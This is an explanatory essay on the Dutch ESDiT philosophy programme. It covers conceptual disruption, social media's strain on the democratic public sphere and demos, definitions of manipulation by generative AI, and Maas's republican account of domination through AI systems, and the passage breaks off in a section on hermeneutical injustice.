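# ESDiT's research on AI, democracy and disrupted political concepts

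## What ESDiT is and what it means by conceptual disruption

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a ten-year research programme in philosophy, based in the Netherlands. Its members study technologies such as artificial intelligence, gene editing and climate engineering, especially how these technologies affect the concepts people use to judge them. ESDiT's founders doubted that ethicists of technology can still rely on their usual method of asking whether a new device respects a value such as autonomy, because the device may also unsettle what people mean by autonomy. The official project description, TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, lists democracy, along with autonomy, responsibility and naturalness, among the concepts that philosophers must rethink.

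### The programme and its people

The Dutch education ministry and the national research council, NWO, fund ESDiT through Gravitation, a scheme for large research consortia. The combined budget from NWO and several universities is €27 million, according to the introduction to *What Do Disruptive Technologies Disrupt?*, the Social Trends Institute's interview with Philip Brey, the philosopher who leads the programme. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023), the programme's textbook, lists Twente, Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Wageningen as the five lead universities. 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, counts seven participating institutions. The University of Illinois, which has a professor on the advisory board, puts the number of researchers at over sixty. Delft dates the project from January 2020 to December 2029. Twente's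 *ESDIT* page gives 2021 to 2025 for the same grant number, which may reflect only Twente's share.

ESDiT has research lines on human beings, nature and society, and a fourth, on synthesis, that combines their methods and works out the implications for philosophy as a whole. Political questions belong mainly to the society line. Describing that line in the interview, Brey said that people had expected the internet to strengthen democracy, but that commercial social media, combined with data analytics and AI, had instead come to support misinformation, radicalisation and political manipulation.

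Elena Ziliotti, a political philosopher at Delft who works on Western and Confucian theories of democracy, led the textbook's chapter on social media and democracy. She wrote it with Matthew Dennis of Eindhoven and two doctoral candidates, Patricia Reyes Benavides at Twente and Arthur Gwagwa at Utrecht. Jeroen Hopster, Guido Löhr and Ibo van de Poel, a professor at Delft, have contributed most to the theory of conceptual disruption. These are the posts they held in 2023. By then Hopster had moved from Twente to Utrecht, Löhr had moved from Eindhoven to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and Sven Nyholm, who has served on the management board, held a chair in Munich. Twente still listed Brey as project leader in 2025.

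### Socially disruptive technologies

The phrase "disruptive technology" comes from business studies. Clayton Christensen, who popularised it in the 1990s, used it for a product that existing customers consider worse but that wins a fringe market with some new attribute, improves, and then overtakes the established firms. His favourite example was small floppy disks. Hopster (2021) argues in *What are socially disruptive technologies?* that this pattern is a poor guide to what worries people about AI or genome editing. The floppy disk fits the pattern, even though it didn't change political structures or the nature of work. Yet Christensen said Uber was not disruptive, on the grounds that it sells much the same service as a taxi firm.

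Hopster therefore begins by defining social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium or entrenched state of affairs in a society's norms, institutions, practices, relations, values or concepts. A socially disruptive technology is one that plays a major role in such a process. *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026) has since revised the definition. No technology is intrinsically disruptive in this sense, since the same technology can disrupt one society and not another. A technology can also be influential without being disruptive. Modern cities would collapse without wastewater treatment, but Hopster calls it socially sustaining because it keeps existing practices going.

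Green energy is harder to classify. Solar panels and wind turbines seem sustaining because they let people keep living energy-intensive lives, but they also end two centuries of reliance on fossil fuels. Hopster replies that every disruptive technology sustains something, and that a technology counts as disruptive if it upsets some important equilibrium. This definition depends heavily on what "important" means, so he lists seven criteria, which he treats as contributing factors rather than necessary conditions. The core criterion is depth, meaning how far a technology reaches into basic beliefs, norms and human capacities. Others include the range of domains affected, how strongly people feel about the change, and how much ethical reflection it invites. That last criterion is a little awkward, because it treats ethicists' attention to a subject as evidence that the subject deserves attention.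 The criteria seem more useful for comparing technologies than for deciding which ones count as disruptive.

### How a technology disrupts a concept

van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may prompt people to revise it. Their standard example is the mechanical ventilator. Once hospitals had ventilators, in the middle of the twentieth century, doctors began to see patients with a beating heart, working lungs, no brain activity and no responsiveness. Such patients had some of the marks of the living and some of the marks of the dead. The doubt had practical consequences, because doctors needed to know whether they could take organs for transplantation. A medical committee considered redefining death, compared the ethical consequences of several options, and in the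 end proposed a new concept, brain death.

The programme's other cases follow the same steps. A technology makes a new condition or practice possible. People reach for a familiar concept and find that its usual criteria conflict or that none of them fit. They cannot ignore the problem, because duties and permissions depend on the classification. They then keep the concept, perhaps with a sharper definition, revise it, or bring in another one. Van de Poel and colleagues stress that keeping the concept can be the right outcome, so disruption does not by itself justify changing it.

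*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023), the textbook's closing chapter, also describes "silent" change, in which people carry a concept into a new domain and its meaning drifts without anyone being puzzled. One of its examples is "digital democracy". The chapter adds that many concepts never had a settled meaning to disrupt. Philosophers call these essentially contested concepts, and democracy is a standard example. A new technology may only restart an old argument about such a concept, and distinguishing this from disruption requires careful attention to the concept's history.

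### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

The textbook sorts conceptual disruptions into three types. In a conceptual gap, people lack a concept they need. For example, many people are upset when someone kicks a social robot, as they would be if someone kicked a person, yet they also expect engineers to design the robot responsibly, an expectation that doesn't apply to people. No existing concept covers something that calls for both responses. In a conceptual overlap, two seemingly incompatible concepts apply to the same thing. A genetically modified tomato is both natural and artificial, and people attach different expectations about health and safety to each concept.

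A conceptual misalignment is less visible because the concept still seems to fit, but using it no longer expresses what its users value. Suppose a drone that selects its own targets mistakes a civilian site for a military one. On the traditional view, people are responsible only for what they control, so the commander may not be responsible, and the drone lacks the awareness to be. The concept of responsibility still gives an answer, that nobody is responsible, but many people find it morally unacceptable. The textbook's political example is that non-citizens now join the online debates that set a country's agenda, so the public sphere no longer matches the demos.

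Hopster and colleagues concede that what one person sees as a conceptual gap, another may see as an overlap. Their own discussion of social robots supports this, since they find all three types of disruption there: an overlap between "alive" and "lifeless", a gap in the vocabulary of moral status, and a possible misalignment if people start to treat robots as beings they owe moral concern. So the typology works better as a set of questions to ask about a case than as a way of counting cases.

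Misalignment poses a bigger difficulty. People notice gaps and overlaps because they hesitate over what to call something. With a misalignment, they talk as fluently as before, and the problem appears only when someone reflects on the values involved. Reporting a misalignment therefore means making a moral claim, and anyone who rejects that claim can deny that technology has disrupted anything. The programme's leading example about democracy is a misalignment, so this difficulty affects the rest of its political work.

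### A rival definition

Some philosophers within the programme are unhappy with both the definition and the typology. They point out that a conceptual gap doesn't challenge the meaning of any existing concept; it means there are too few concepts. Disruption also doesn't require uncertainty about how to classify things. Astronomers who looked for bodies around other stars knew that these were not planets as then defined, and they coined "exoplanet" without much deliberation. Uncertainty can also arise without disruption, as in 2011, when physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light because of a badly attached cable.

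They instead define a conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a single concept, a cluster of related concepts, or a whole conceptual scheme. They prefer the term "conflict" to "overlap" because two concepts can overlap harmlessly (a brown dog is both brown and a dog). A conflict arises when a known fact contradicts something that users of a concept take for granted. On this account, the ventilator produced two disruptions in sequence. The first was a conflict. A patient who could not breathe unaided counted as dead and a patient with a beating heart counted as alive, but now one patient could fit both descriptions. Experts resolved the conflict by tying death to the loss of brain activity. This led to the second disruption, a gap, because doctors had no name for a dead patient whose heart was still beating. The term "brain death" filled it. They also distinguish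 disruption from conceptual change, because a breakdown in the use of concepts may pass without changing any of them.

This account is tidier, and it explains why earlier writers had put the ventilator in different categories. But its proponents leave misalignment for later work, and it is not obvious how the account could include it, since the textbook describes a misaligned concept as one that functions smoothly. Either "normal functioning" has to include serving the right values, in which case the definition again depends on a moral judgement, or the mismatch between public sphere and demos is a political problem but not a conceptual disruption. In the second case, the problem would be just as serious, but the programme's distinctive vocabulary would be less necessary for describing it.

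### Concepts or only conceptions?

Löhr has raised a more basic doubt in an episode of the ESDiT podcast, suggesting that these technologies may change only our conceptions and not our concepts. The distinction is familiar from John Rawls, who held that people can share the concept of justice while disagreeing about conceptions of it, that is, specific interpretations such as his own "justice as fairness". Hopster and colleagues apply it to the democratic public sphere. Social media have made it hard to say where such a sphere is located, because territory no longer marks its boundary. The concept has not necessarily failed, since one can keep it and argue about several conceptions of it. For Hopster and colleagues, a challenge to a conception may still qualify as a lesser kind of conceptual disruption.

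This distinction matters little in practice for a word like "planet", but for a political concept it affects what critics can say. A government might replace elections with an AI system that infers citizens' wishes from their data, and call the result democracy for the digital age. If democracy is one concept, roughly rule by the people as political equals, then the government is offering a conception of it, and opponents can argue that this conception fails to meet the shared standard. If the concept itself has changed, the government and its opponents may just be using the same word for different things. The opponents then have to argue that the old concept was better, which is harder when the other side has already adopted the new one.

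That seems a good reason to read political cases as disputes over conceptions wherever possible. This reading also leaves room for radical change. Extending the vote to women changed who belonged to the demos, yet few people would say that suffragists and their opponents were talking about different subjects. But the reading works only if the concept has an agreed core. Hopster and colleagues offer no test for where a concept's core ends, and people who disagree about democracy often disagree about where its core ends.

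### Conceptual engineering and who decides

ESDiT proposes to respond to disruption with conceptual engineering, which Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, define as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. It is usually contrasted with conceptual analysis, in which philosophers try to find out what a concept already means. If a technology has made a concept inadequate, describing the concept more accurately won't fix it, so someone has to ask which concept people ought to use. Conceptual engineering can also aim to adapt concepts to new circumstances, which van de Poel (2025) lists alongside improving them. Hospitals, for example, had no need for a concept of brain death before the ventilator.

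Hopster and colleagues mention natural equality and privacy as precedents for conceptual engineering. Hobbes and Locke introduced natural equality in the seventeenth century, and others turned it into political equality and equality before the law. Privacy became a distinct notion only in the late nineteenth century. Hopster and colleagues use Pluto to illustrate the procedure. New telescopes revealed many objects like it, which threatened the assumption that planets are few. The International Astronomical Union then chose a definition that excluded these objects, including Pluto, and the new usage had to spread. Conceptual engineering typically starts with a challenge, followed by a decision about what to do and an effort to get people to adopt the result.

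P. F. Strawson objected that Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing vague terms with exact ones only changes the subject and leaves questions about the original concept unanswered. Hopster and colleagues accept that this happened in the case of Pluto but deny that it did any harm, because astronomers were better off discussing the new subject. That is convincing for astronomy, where the people affected share a purpose and recognise a body that can settle definitions, but it applies poorly to politics. Citizens who complain that they have lost control over decisions do not want a definition of self-rule under which they have kept it, and changing the subject in this way could itself harm them.

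Much therefore depends on who does the conceptual engineering. Hopster and colleagues ask whether experts should decide, as they did with Pluto's reclassification, or whether others should take part. They treat this as a matter of procedural justice but do not answer it, and they leave the politics of putting new concepts into use to further research. Van de Poel and colleagues complicate the question by noting that disruption is relative to a framework. Legal rights for a river upset Western ideas of personhood far more than Māori ones, and Ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought, already includes ancestors and future generations in the moral community. A panel drawn from one tradition could easily assume that whatever disrupts its own concepts disrupts everyone's.

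The question of who should decide what democracy means is also circular. The natural answer is the people, since it would be odd for a few philosophers to settle the meaning of self-rule on everyone else's behalf. But "the people" is one of the disputed concepts, and any vote on who belongs to it requires first deciding who can vote.

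## How digital platforms unsettle the public sphere and the idea of the people

Social media is ESDiT's main example of uncertainty about who "the people" are. In *Social Media and Democracy*, Ziliotti, Reyes Benavides and colleagues (2023) argue that platforms such as Facebook let outsiders take part in debates that used to be mostly among one country's citizens, and that this strains the concept of democracy. They start from changes in political practice that few people would dispute, but their claim about the concept of democracy is much easier to dispute.

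### Three levels of disruption

Platforms affect relations among citizens by changing how people see political problems and what they can do about them. A ranking algorithm may hide how varied opinion is, but live video can show people what others are going through. A platform's design also limits the forms political speech can take. Someone can answer a minister's proposal with an angry emoji, share it, or remix it into a short video, but a character limit leaves little room for a qualified objection.

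In national politics, cheap publishing has weakened the editors and fact-checkers who used to vouch for sources. As a result, independent journalists and underrepresented groups have gained an audience, but so has alarming material, which algorithms may favour because it holds attention. Ziliotti and colleagues worry about polarisation. They also describe how political leaders now speak directly to voters, which makes parties less important, a shift in power that a better algorithm would not reverse.

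Movements such as Fridays for Future have used digital platforms to mobilise people across many countries without a formal organisation, but these platforms can also inflame conflict. Sumiala, Tikka and Valaskivi studied the Twitter conversation after the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. They found that the speed of the exchange encouraged people to rely on stereotypes, which stirred up hostility between secular and Muslim groups.

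The argument about the demos depends mostly on the international effects, so it would still hold if filter bubbles and polarisation mattered less than Ziliotti and colleagues suppose.

### From an open debate to a mismatched people

Philosophers hold many conceptions of democracy, which Ziliotti and colleagues sort into two kinds. On an institutional conception, democracy is a set of institutions, such as regular elections, through which free and equal citizens govern themselves. On a social conception, it is a way of living together, which shows in a lively civil society. Most conceptions of either kind include a public sphere, an idea they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

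1. Democracy is government by the demos, and in a modern state the demos consists of the country's citizens.
2. Citizens form their opinions and identify common problems in a public sphere, and this debate shapes the political agenda.
3. On social media, non-citizens can join the debate on the same terms as citizens.
4. The public sphere has therefore become international.
5. The demos is still national.
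6. So the people who shape the agenda are no longer the people who are supposed to govern themselves, and it becomes doubtful whether the result is government by the people.

The programme classifies this mismatch as a conceptual misalignment. It is a problem only if the people who shape the debate and the people who govern themselves ought to be roughly the same, a premise that Ziliotti and colleagues leave implicit. That premise is not obviously true. A voter who changes her mind after reading a foreign economist has not lost any control over her vote, and a public sphere closed to foreign arguments would probably serve her worse.

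The claim about equal terms is also too strong. Ziliotti and colleagues themselves describe platform companies as gatekeepers of political expression. If that is right, citizens and outsiders can all post, but the company's software largely determines how many people see each post.

### A referendum on a foreign-owned platform

Suppose a country with three million voters holds a referendum on damming a river that flows into a neighbouring state. Most of the public argument takes place on a platform whose owner is based on another continent. The platform ranks posts by the reactions they attract.

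A farmer who lives near the site posts a careful explanation of how the dam would affect irrigation. About 2,000 people react, nearly all of them local. On the same day, an anonymous account posts a video claiming that the neighbouring state is paying the dam's opponents. It gets 50,000 reactions, 45,000 of them from abroad. The algorithm doesn't account for nationality, so the video goes to the top of feeds inside the country. Journalists cover it because so many people are talking about it, and ministers have to respond. By the last week of the campaign, people are arguing mainly about loyalty and few have heard anything about irrigation, and the dam wins the vote with 50.4 per cent.

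Only citizens voted in the referendum, and officials counted the ballots correctly. But democracy also requires citizens to choose what a referendum is about, and here they did not really do so. Ziliotti and colleagues worry about this loss of self-government.

The example also shows a gap in their argument. People who fish downstream, across the border, would lose water if the dam went ahead, and they posted about it too. They are not citizens, but they arguably have a better claim to be heard than most voters, who live nowhere near the river. If all foreign participation counts as a departure from self-rule, there is no way to distinguish these people from the anonymous account.

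### Is any of this new?

States have always interfered in each other's politics. A critic can therefore argue that social media have changed only political practice and that the concepts still work. For example, someone who complains that foreigners swung a referendum is successfully using the ordinary concept of the demos to say what went wrong.

Ziliotti and colleagues accept that hardly any public sphere has ever been free of international influence, but argue that the degree of openness is what matters, and that it is now unprecedented. A difference in degree can matter to a concept (a village that keeps growing eventually stops being a village). But they do not estimate how open a national public sphere can become before the concept no longer applies, or how open real debates have become. They do mention that language excludes some outsiders, which suggests that openness varies a lot.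 An argument in Icelandic about fishing quotas, for example, is presumably much less open than one in English about immigration.

The referendum suggests a stronger reply than theirs, which is that foreign influence through a platform seems to differ in kind from foreign influence through a newspaper. If the accusation had appeared in a foreign-owned newspaper in 1930, an editor would have had to choose it, and readers could have found out who owned the paper. Enthusiasm among readers abroad would not have pushed the farmer's letter out of the local press. On the platform, reactions from abroad affect which of their fellow citizens people hear from, so outsiders help decide, mostly without meaning to, how citizens talk to each other.

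This reply gives a good reason to rethink the public sphere, as the media scholar Ingrid Volkmer has proposed doing for an age of globalisation, but much less reason to think that the concept of the demos is being disrupted. At least if the demos is defined institutionally, officials can still draw up an electoral roll and people still understand what it is for.

### Democracy as a way of life

The idea of the demos comes under more pressure if democracy is understood as a way of life. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, held that people develop as individuals through the experiences they share in a democratic community. His model was the township, where neighbours met to settle matters such as roads and schools. Ziliotti and colleagues ask whether this kind of democratic life is still possible when people share so many of their important experiences with strangers on other continents. Dewey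 might have found the question familiar, since he thought in the 1920s that industry, railways and the telegraph had already broken up the local communities he described. This history supports his worry, but it also supports the critic who says that the disruption is old.

The Confucian political theorists Roger Ames, David Hall, Tan Sor-hoon and Sungmoon Kim argue that the Confucian tradition is incompatible with Western liberal democracy but can support democracy as a way of life, because Confucians, like Dewey, think that people cultivate themselves mainly in community. If social media undermine community life, they also threaten this non-Western theory of democracy.

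Dennis and Ziliotti (2022), in *Living Well Together Online*, use the same tradition more constructively, looking for Confucian ideas that could guide the design of future platforms. Theories of digital wellbeing tend to focus on the individual, such as how to control one's time online. Dennis and Ziliotti accept that this helps with self-regulation but think it leaves out how social media connect people. In Confucian ethics, nobody flourishes alone, and people are defined by their roles towards a partner, a family, a society or a nation, which they can learn to fill better. Sta. Maria (2025), in *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life*, a Delft dissertation that Ziliotti co-supervised, extends the approach to abusive behaviour in online games and to polarisation. Sta. Maria criticises the usual remedies for polarisation for relying too heavily on reasoning, and recommends deliberation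 that gives emotions a larger part.

This work addresses relations among citizens better than the mismatch between the public sphere and the demos. A Confucian role belongs to a relationship, but the farmer and the anonymous account have no relationship with each other. Many of the classical roles are also unequal, such as parent and child or ruler and subject, whereas citizens in a democracy are supposed to meet as equals. A designer who wanted to build on Confucian ethics would first have to say what role one stranger has towards another in a political argument.

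### Manipulation by machines

The nationality of whoever posted the video about the dam has little to do with what seems wrong with it, since a domestic campaign could have used it to the same effect. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) offers a way to describe this kind of wrong. Klenk, a Delft philosopher working within ESDiT, asks how designers could build generative AI that does not manipulate people, and argues that the answer depends on which definition of manipulation they adopt.

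Manipulation does not have to be hidden. Buyers may know why an estate agent has filled a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the agent is still manipulating them. The popular definition of manipulation as hidden influence excludes such cases. It also shifts responsibility onto victims, because if manipulation stops once people notice it, the natural remedy is to train them to notice. Another definition, that manipulation bypasses reason, covers too much, since people accept most of what others tell them without conscious deliberation, and too little, since peer pressure need not bypass reason.

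The philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by the intention to trick someone into a mistaken belief, desire or emotion. This definition works well for fraud but less well when a company's software tests several web designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That design may be manipulative even though nobody meant to trick anyone.

Klenk's own proposal is the indifference criterion. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means. The aim can be a function instead of an intention, so the criterion also applies to software. A recommender system functions manipulatively if it shows political content because the content holds attention rather than because it helps people judge whom to vote for. The algorithm in the referendum would count as manipulative regardless of who owned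 it or where the posts came from.

Klenk admits that the criterion might condemn all generative AI, which would make it useless for separating good systems from bad ones. One possible test is to compare what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. But someone has to decide which reasons are relevant, and that is much of what people disagree about in a referendum. Klenk also warns against leaving the definition entirely to public opinion, because a persuasive AI system could convince its users that covert influence is legitimate.

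Ziliotti and colleagues wrote before chatbots were in wide use, and they describe debates that other citizens can see and answer, whereas conversations with a chatbot are usually private. How much this matters depends partly on how far such conversations change minds, and two 2026 papers give quite different impressions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, three on British policy questions and one on charitable giving. AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political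 views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. The covert design seems closer to how a biased chatbot would reach voters, and so a better guide to everyday risk, because most people do not sit down to be persuaded. One point could still have reversed the vote on the dam, but only if more than two-fifths of voters had used such a chatbot and it had pushed them all the same way.

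Hackenburg and colleagues' results also complicate definitions of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The AI systems in the experiments did give reasons, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. But people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so being able to inspect the reasons did not protect them much. The researchers had instructed the systems to provide information because earlier work had found this to be the most persuasive strategy, so Klenk's criterion might well count these conversations as manipulative. That verdict seems about right for a conversation full of false claims, but harsh for one full of true and relevant facts. Perhaps a definition of manipulation needs to consider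 the quality of the reasons as well as the motive for giving them.

### Designers, juries and regulators

Ziliotti and colleagues think engineers and designers have a political as well as an ethical responsibility, because their choices about post length, reactions and storage affect how citizens form preferences. They also discuss a proposal by Josh Simons and Dipayan Ghosh to involve citizens' juries in the major policy decisions of large technology companies. They consider it a partial solution at best, and note that democracies already accept some institutions that voters do not directly control, such as the US Supreme Court, provided these serve democratic ends. The deeper problem may be a lack of effective regulation and of common rules about which sources count as reliable. So they suggest public regulation of the privately owned platforms, with enough room for underrepresented voices.

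*What Is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* objects that reforms of this kind tend to assume social media have a constructive part to play in democracy, when their proper place is far from obvious. The objection has some force against the juries, because someone has to decide that a platform should be a democratic forum before citizens can help run it as one. It is also unclear whose citizens should sit on the jury for a platform with users in a hundred countries.

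Ziliotti and colleagues doubt that national regulation can succeed, because platforms cross borders and a state cannot regulate what people produce outside its territory. They conclude that only a global response would be effective. This may be too pessimistic. The state in the example cannot stop foreigners from posting, but it could require the platform to ignore foreign reactions when it ranks posts for users inside the country. The platform might leave a market of three million voters rather than comply, and the rule would also hurt emigrants and the people who fish downstream. But no single people could hold a global regulator to account, so global regulation would recreate, in another form, the mismatch between those who shape a country's debate and those who live under its laws.

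States' poor control over online debate also has benefits. In 2013 an anonymous Facebook account called Baba Jukwa began publishing reports of state corruption in Zimbabwe and gained more than 100,000 followers. The government tried hard to identify the person behind it, even approaching Facebook, but failed. A law requiring platforms to identify users, so that regulators could discount foreign reactions, might have led the government to the author.

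## Power and justice when people depend on AI systems

The person behind the Baba Jukwa account was safe only as long as the government failed to find them, and political philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position is free. In her Delft doctoral dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Jonne Maas (2025) applies this disagreement to AI. She argues that the usual liberal idea of freedom does not capture what is wrong when people depend on AI systems whose makers and operators they cannot hold to account.

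Her work comes from one of ESDiT's member universities, not from the programme itself. The dissertation credits Humane AI Net, an EU-funded project. She has personal links to ESDiT, since van de Poel sat on her examining committee and one of her co-authors, Herman Veluwenkamp, has written on conceptual engineering with Hopster.

### Two ideas of freedom

On the liberal view that Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free if nobody obstructs or coerces their choices. Neo-republicans such as Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner (the name is unrelated to the American party) object that this would make a slave free whenever his master left him alone, even though the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him. Neo-republicans therefore define freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary, uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's choices. Interference is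 compatible with freedom if the people subject to it control it, as citizens of a working democracy control taxation.

Maas uses the distinction to criticise Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". For Zuboff, people lose freedom when a company such as Google captures their data and steers their behaviour. Maas thinks they lose it as soon as the company can do so unchecked. She finds the same focus on harmful acts in much of AI ethics and traces it to John Stuart Mill's principle that power over people is justified only to prevent harm to others. Researchers who start from harm tend to look for biased or damaging outputs and pay less attention to who decided the system should exist.

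In ESDiT's terms this looks like a conceptual misalignment, because the liberal conception of freedom still applies but leaves out something people value. Yet it had the same flaw when applied to slaves long before computers, and the republican conception goes back to ancient Rome. AI seems to provide a new reason to prefer one old conception of freedom to another, which is a more modest claim than that technology has disrupted the concept.

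### From dependence to domination

Maas first set out her central argument in 2022. The people who develop and deploy a machine-learning system decide how it behaves, for example by choosing a definition of fairness or an acceptable error rate, while other people need its output to get something they want. She borrows from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a theorist of social power, the principle that Y has power over X if X needs Y's action to reach a goal. A loan applicant needs the bank's approval, so the bank has power over her, and so do the people who built its scoring system.

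Power of this kind is domination only if it is also unaccountable. Maas argues that it often is, because a system that learns from data can behave in ways its designers did not choose and may be too opaque for anyone to trace its decisions to a person. She concludes only that there is a potential for domination, which comes in degrees. A loan applicant is more dependent if there is only one bank to choose from instead of ten, and has more at stake if they need the money for a home than if they want spare cash.

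Maas (2024) argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that all citizens of digital societies live under domination, including those who have only met "seemingly more innocent" systems that treat them well. Maas reasons that everyone has basic liberties, that these increasingly depend on AI systems in health care, finance, the courts and public administration, and that regulation is ineffective. Basic liberties here are whatever the members of a society agree that everyone needs to function there. A person can live without Facebook, with some inconvenience, but can hardly opt out of AI systems in all these areas.

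### A score that does no harm

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households. Every month, a model gives each household a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the benefits agency suspends payment to any that score above 70. One claimant has scored 12 every month for six years and has always received her money. She knows the score exists, but the agency won't tell her what goes into it, and no court or ombudsman can examine it.

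If freedom is non-interference, the score has not affected her freedom. But on Maas's view she has been unfree for all six years, because the agency could lower the threshold, or its supplier could start treating irregular working hours as a warning sign, and she might then lose her rent money with no way to object.

Suppose the agency publishes its criteria and gives reasons for each suspension, and an independent tribunal can overturn a score and order changes to the model. One month a clerk mistypes the claimant's income. She scores 73, goes two weeks without payment, and wins her appeal. She has suffered more interference than under the old arrangement but less domination. Someone without savings might still prefer six years of uninterrupted payments under the old arrangement to two weeks without money for rent, and it would be odd to call that preference confused.

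A liberal can also reply that freedom depends on both actual interference and its probability. The claimant's chance of suspension was small under the old arrangement, so she lost a little freedom, and the liberal can explain this without a special notion of domination. This reply explains much of the case, but the agency controlled that probability, which gave her a reason to avoid drawing attention to herself, perhaps by turning down shift work or not complaining about a rude official. The two views also suggest different reforms. A liberal might be satisfied with a more accurate model, whereas a republican would want claimants to have some control over the model even if it never made a mistake.

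### Does all dependence on experts count?

People depend on surgeons and pilots all the time without being dominated by them. Maas accepts that everyone depends on others and objects only to arbitrary dependence. She compares control to riding a horse, where the rider doesn't have to steer while the horse is going the right way, as long as the rider could. Patients have this latent control over surgeons because they can refuse an operation, get a second opinion, complain to a medical board or sue.

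This is a good answer, but it weakens the part of her argument that relies on opacity. Patients can hold surgeons to account without understanding surgery. Similarly, a law could make the benefits agency liable for every wrongful suspension, however the model arrived at it, and the claimant could win by proving what she earned. In her 2024 paper, Maas still says that accountability plausibly requires explainability, but she adds that explainability is not enough, because a dictator who explains when and why he will interfere is still a dictator. The second point is more convincing. Explanations matter most for problems that nobody can see from a single file, such as the indirect ethnic discrimination that critics found in the Dutch system for detecting childcare benefits fraud.

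The claim that all citizens live under domination is also less informative than it sounds, because it doesn't distinguish the parents whom the Dutch system flagged from a rich citizen who has never applied for a benefit. Maas can say that the parents were dominated much more, which is surely right. But then the important question is how much each person is dominated, and she offers factors to consider but no way of weighing them against each other.

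### Who is the master?

It is harder to say who dominates the claimant than who dominates a slave, because managers commission a model, programmers write it, outside experts advise on it, and strangers contribute open-source code. Maas replies that no single programmer has much power over a single claimant, but that the developers and deployers have it together. But many of these people have never heard of each other, and as a group they have no will, so they cannot decide to spare the claimant or to harm her. Elsewhere Maas describes domination as a relation between the AI and the person subjected to it. This account has the same problem, because a fraud score has no will either.

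Muldoon and Raekstad (2023), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, give a simpler answer for ride-hailing and food delivery, where owners and managers use algorithms to dominate workers. The same answer works for the benefits office, because the agency chose the score, sets the threshold and could abandon both at any time. The supplier also dominates if it can change the model without asking, but the open-source contributor does not. This answer keeps most of Maas's argument and makes it clear whom a court should summon.

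The usual account of domination, in which one agent dominates another, may leave out the wider structures that Bernd Hoeksema (2025) emphasises in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, a dissertation he wrote at Radboud University in Nijmegen, outside ESDiT. His opening example is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which allowed him to fire about half the staff, restore banned accounts and briefly ban several journalists. Hoeksema argues that platforms also exercise arbitrary power indirectly, by shaping the social, economic and technological structures in which everyone else has to operate. He therefore adds structural domination to the usual account. Maas likewise blames wider structures, in particular an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation.

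If every city in a region has built its records around one supplier's software, the benefits agency may be unable to replace the model even if it wants to. Such structures matter, but it seems clearer to treat them as causes of domination than as another kind of master, because a structure can't answer a complaint.

### Accountability and ownership

Maas sees two general ways to end domination: equalising power or making it accountable. She rejects the first as unrealistic because most people have neither the knowledge nor the wish to build AI systems. She proposes regulation with external audits, since internal checks leave the same people in charge, and cites evidence that ethics guidelines hardly influence what developers do. She also proposes involving affected people in design from the planning stage onwards, through methods such as participatory design, so that they can contest choices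 before an opaque system is running. She admits that these methods are vague about whom to include.

By 2024 Maas had become more sceptical of participation, because developers can consult people and then ignore them. She now wants regulation to give citizens "participation teeth", legal powers to make developers act on what they say. Musk's Twitter polls, which Hoeksema describes, are an example of participation without such powers. In December 2022 Musk asked users whether he should step down as head of the company and promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, and 57.5 per cent said yes. He handed over the post of chief executive some months later but kept the company, and users had no power to make him hold the vote or honour it.

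Even binding participation might not protect the claimant, because most residents of her city do not receive housing benefit and might well vote for a harsher fraud score. She needs an individual right of appeal at least as much as she needs a seat on a panel.

Changing ownership is another possible remedy. In *Digital Sovereignty, the Private Sector, and a Social Republican Alternative*, Hoeksema (2024) criticises the EU's digital strategy for relying on large technology companies and recommends digital commons and public media platforms instead. Maas also suggests exploring new forms of ownership and questions the assumption that companies should be free to innovate as they like. Changing ownership may be promising for platforms, but it would do little for the benefits claimant, because the office that scores her is already public.

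### When people lack the words to object

A right of appeal is of little use to someone who cannot say what is wrong with a decision. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this problem hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience because the shared stock of concepts lacks one they need. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* retells her example of Carmita Wood, who was harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. The man who harassed her also lacked the term, but this did not harm him. A missing concept is an injustice when it harms the hermeneutically marginalised, Fricker's term for people who have had little say in which concepts everyone uses.

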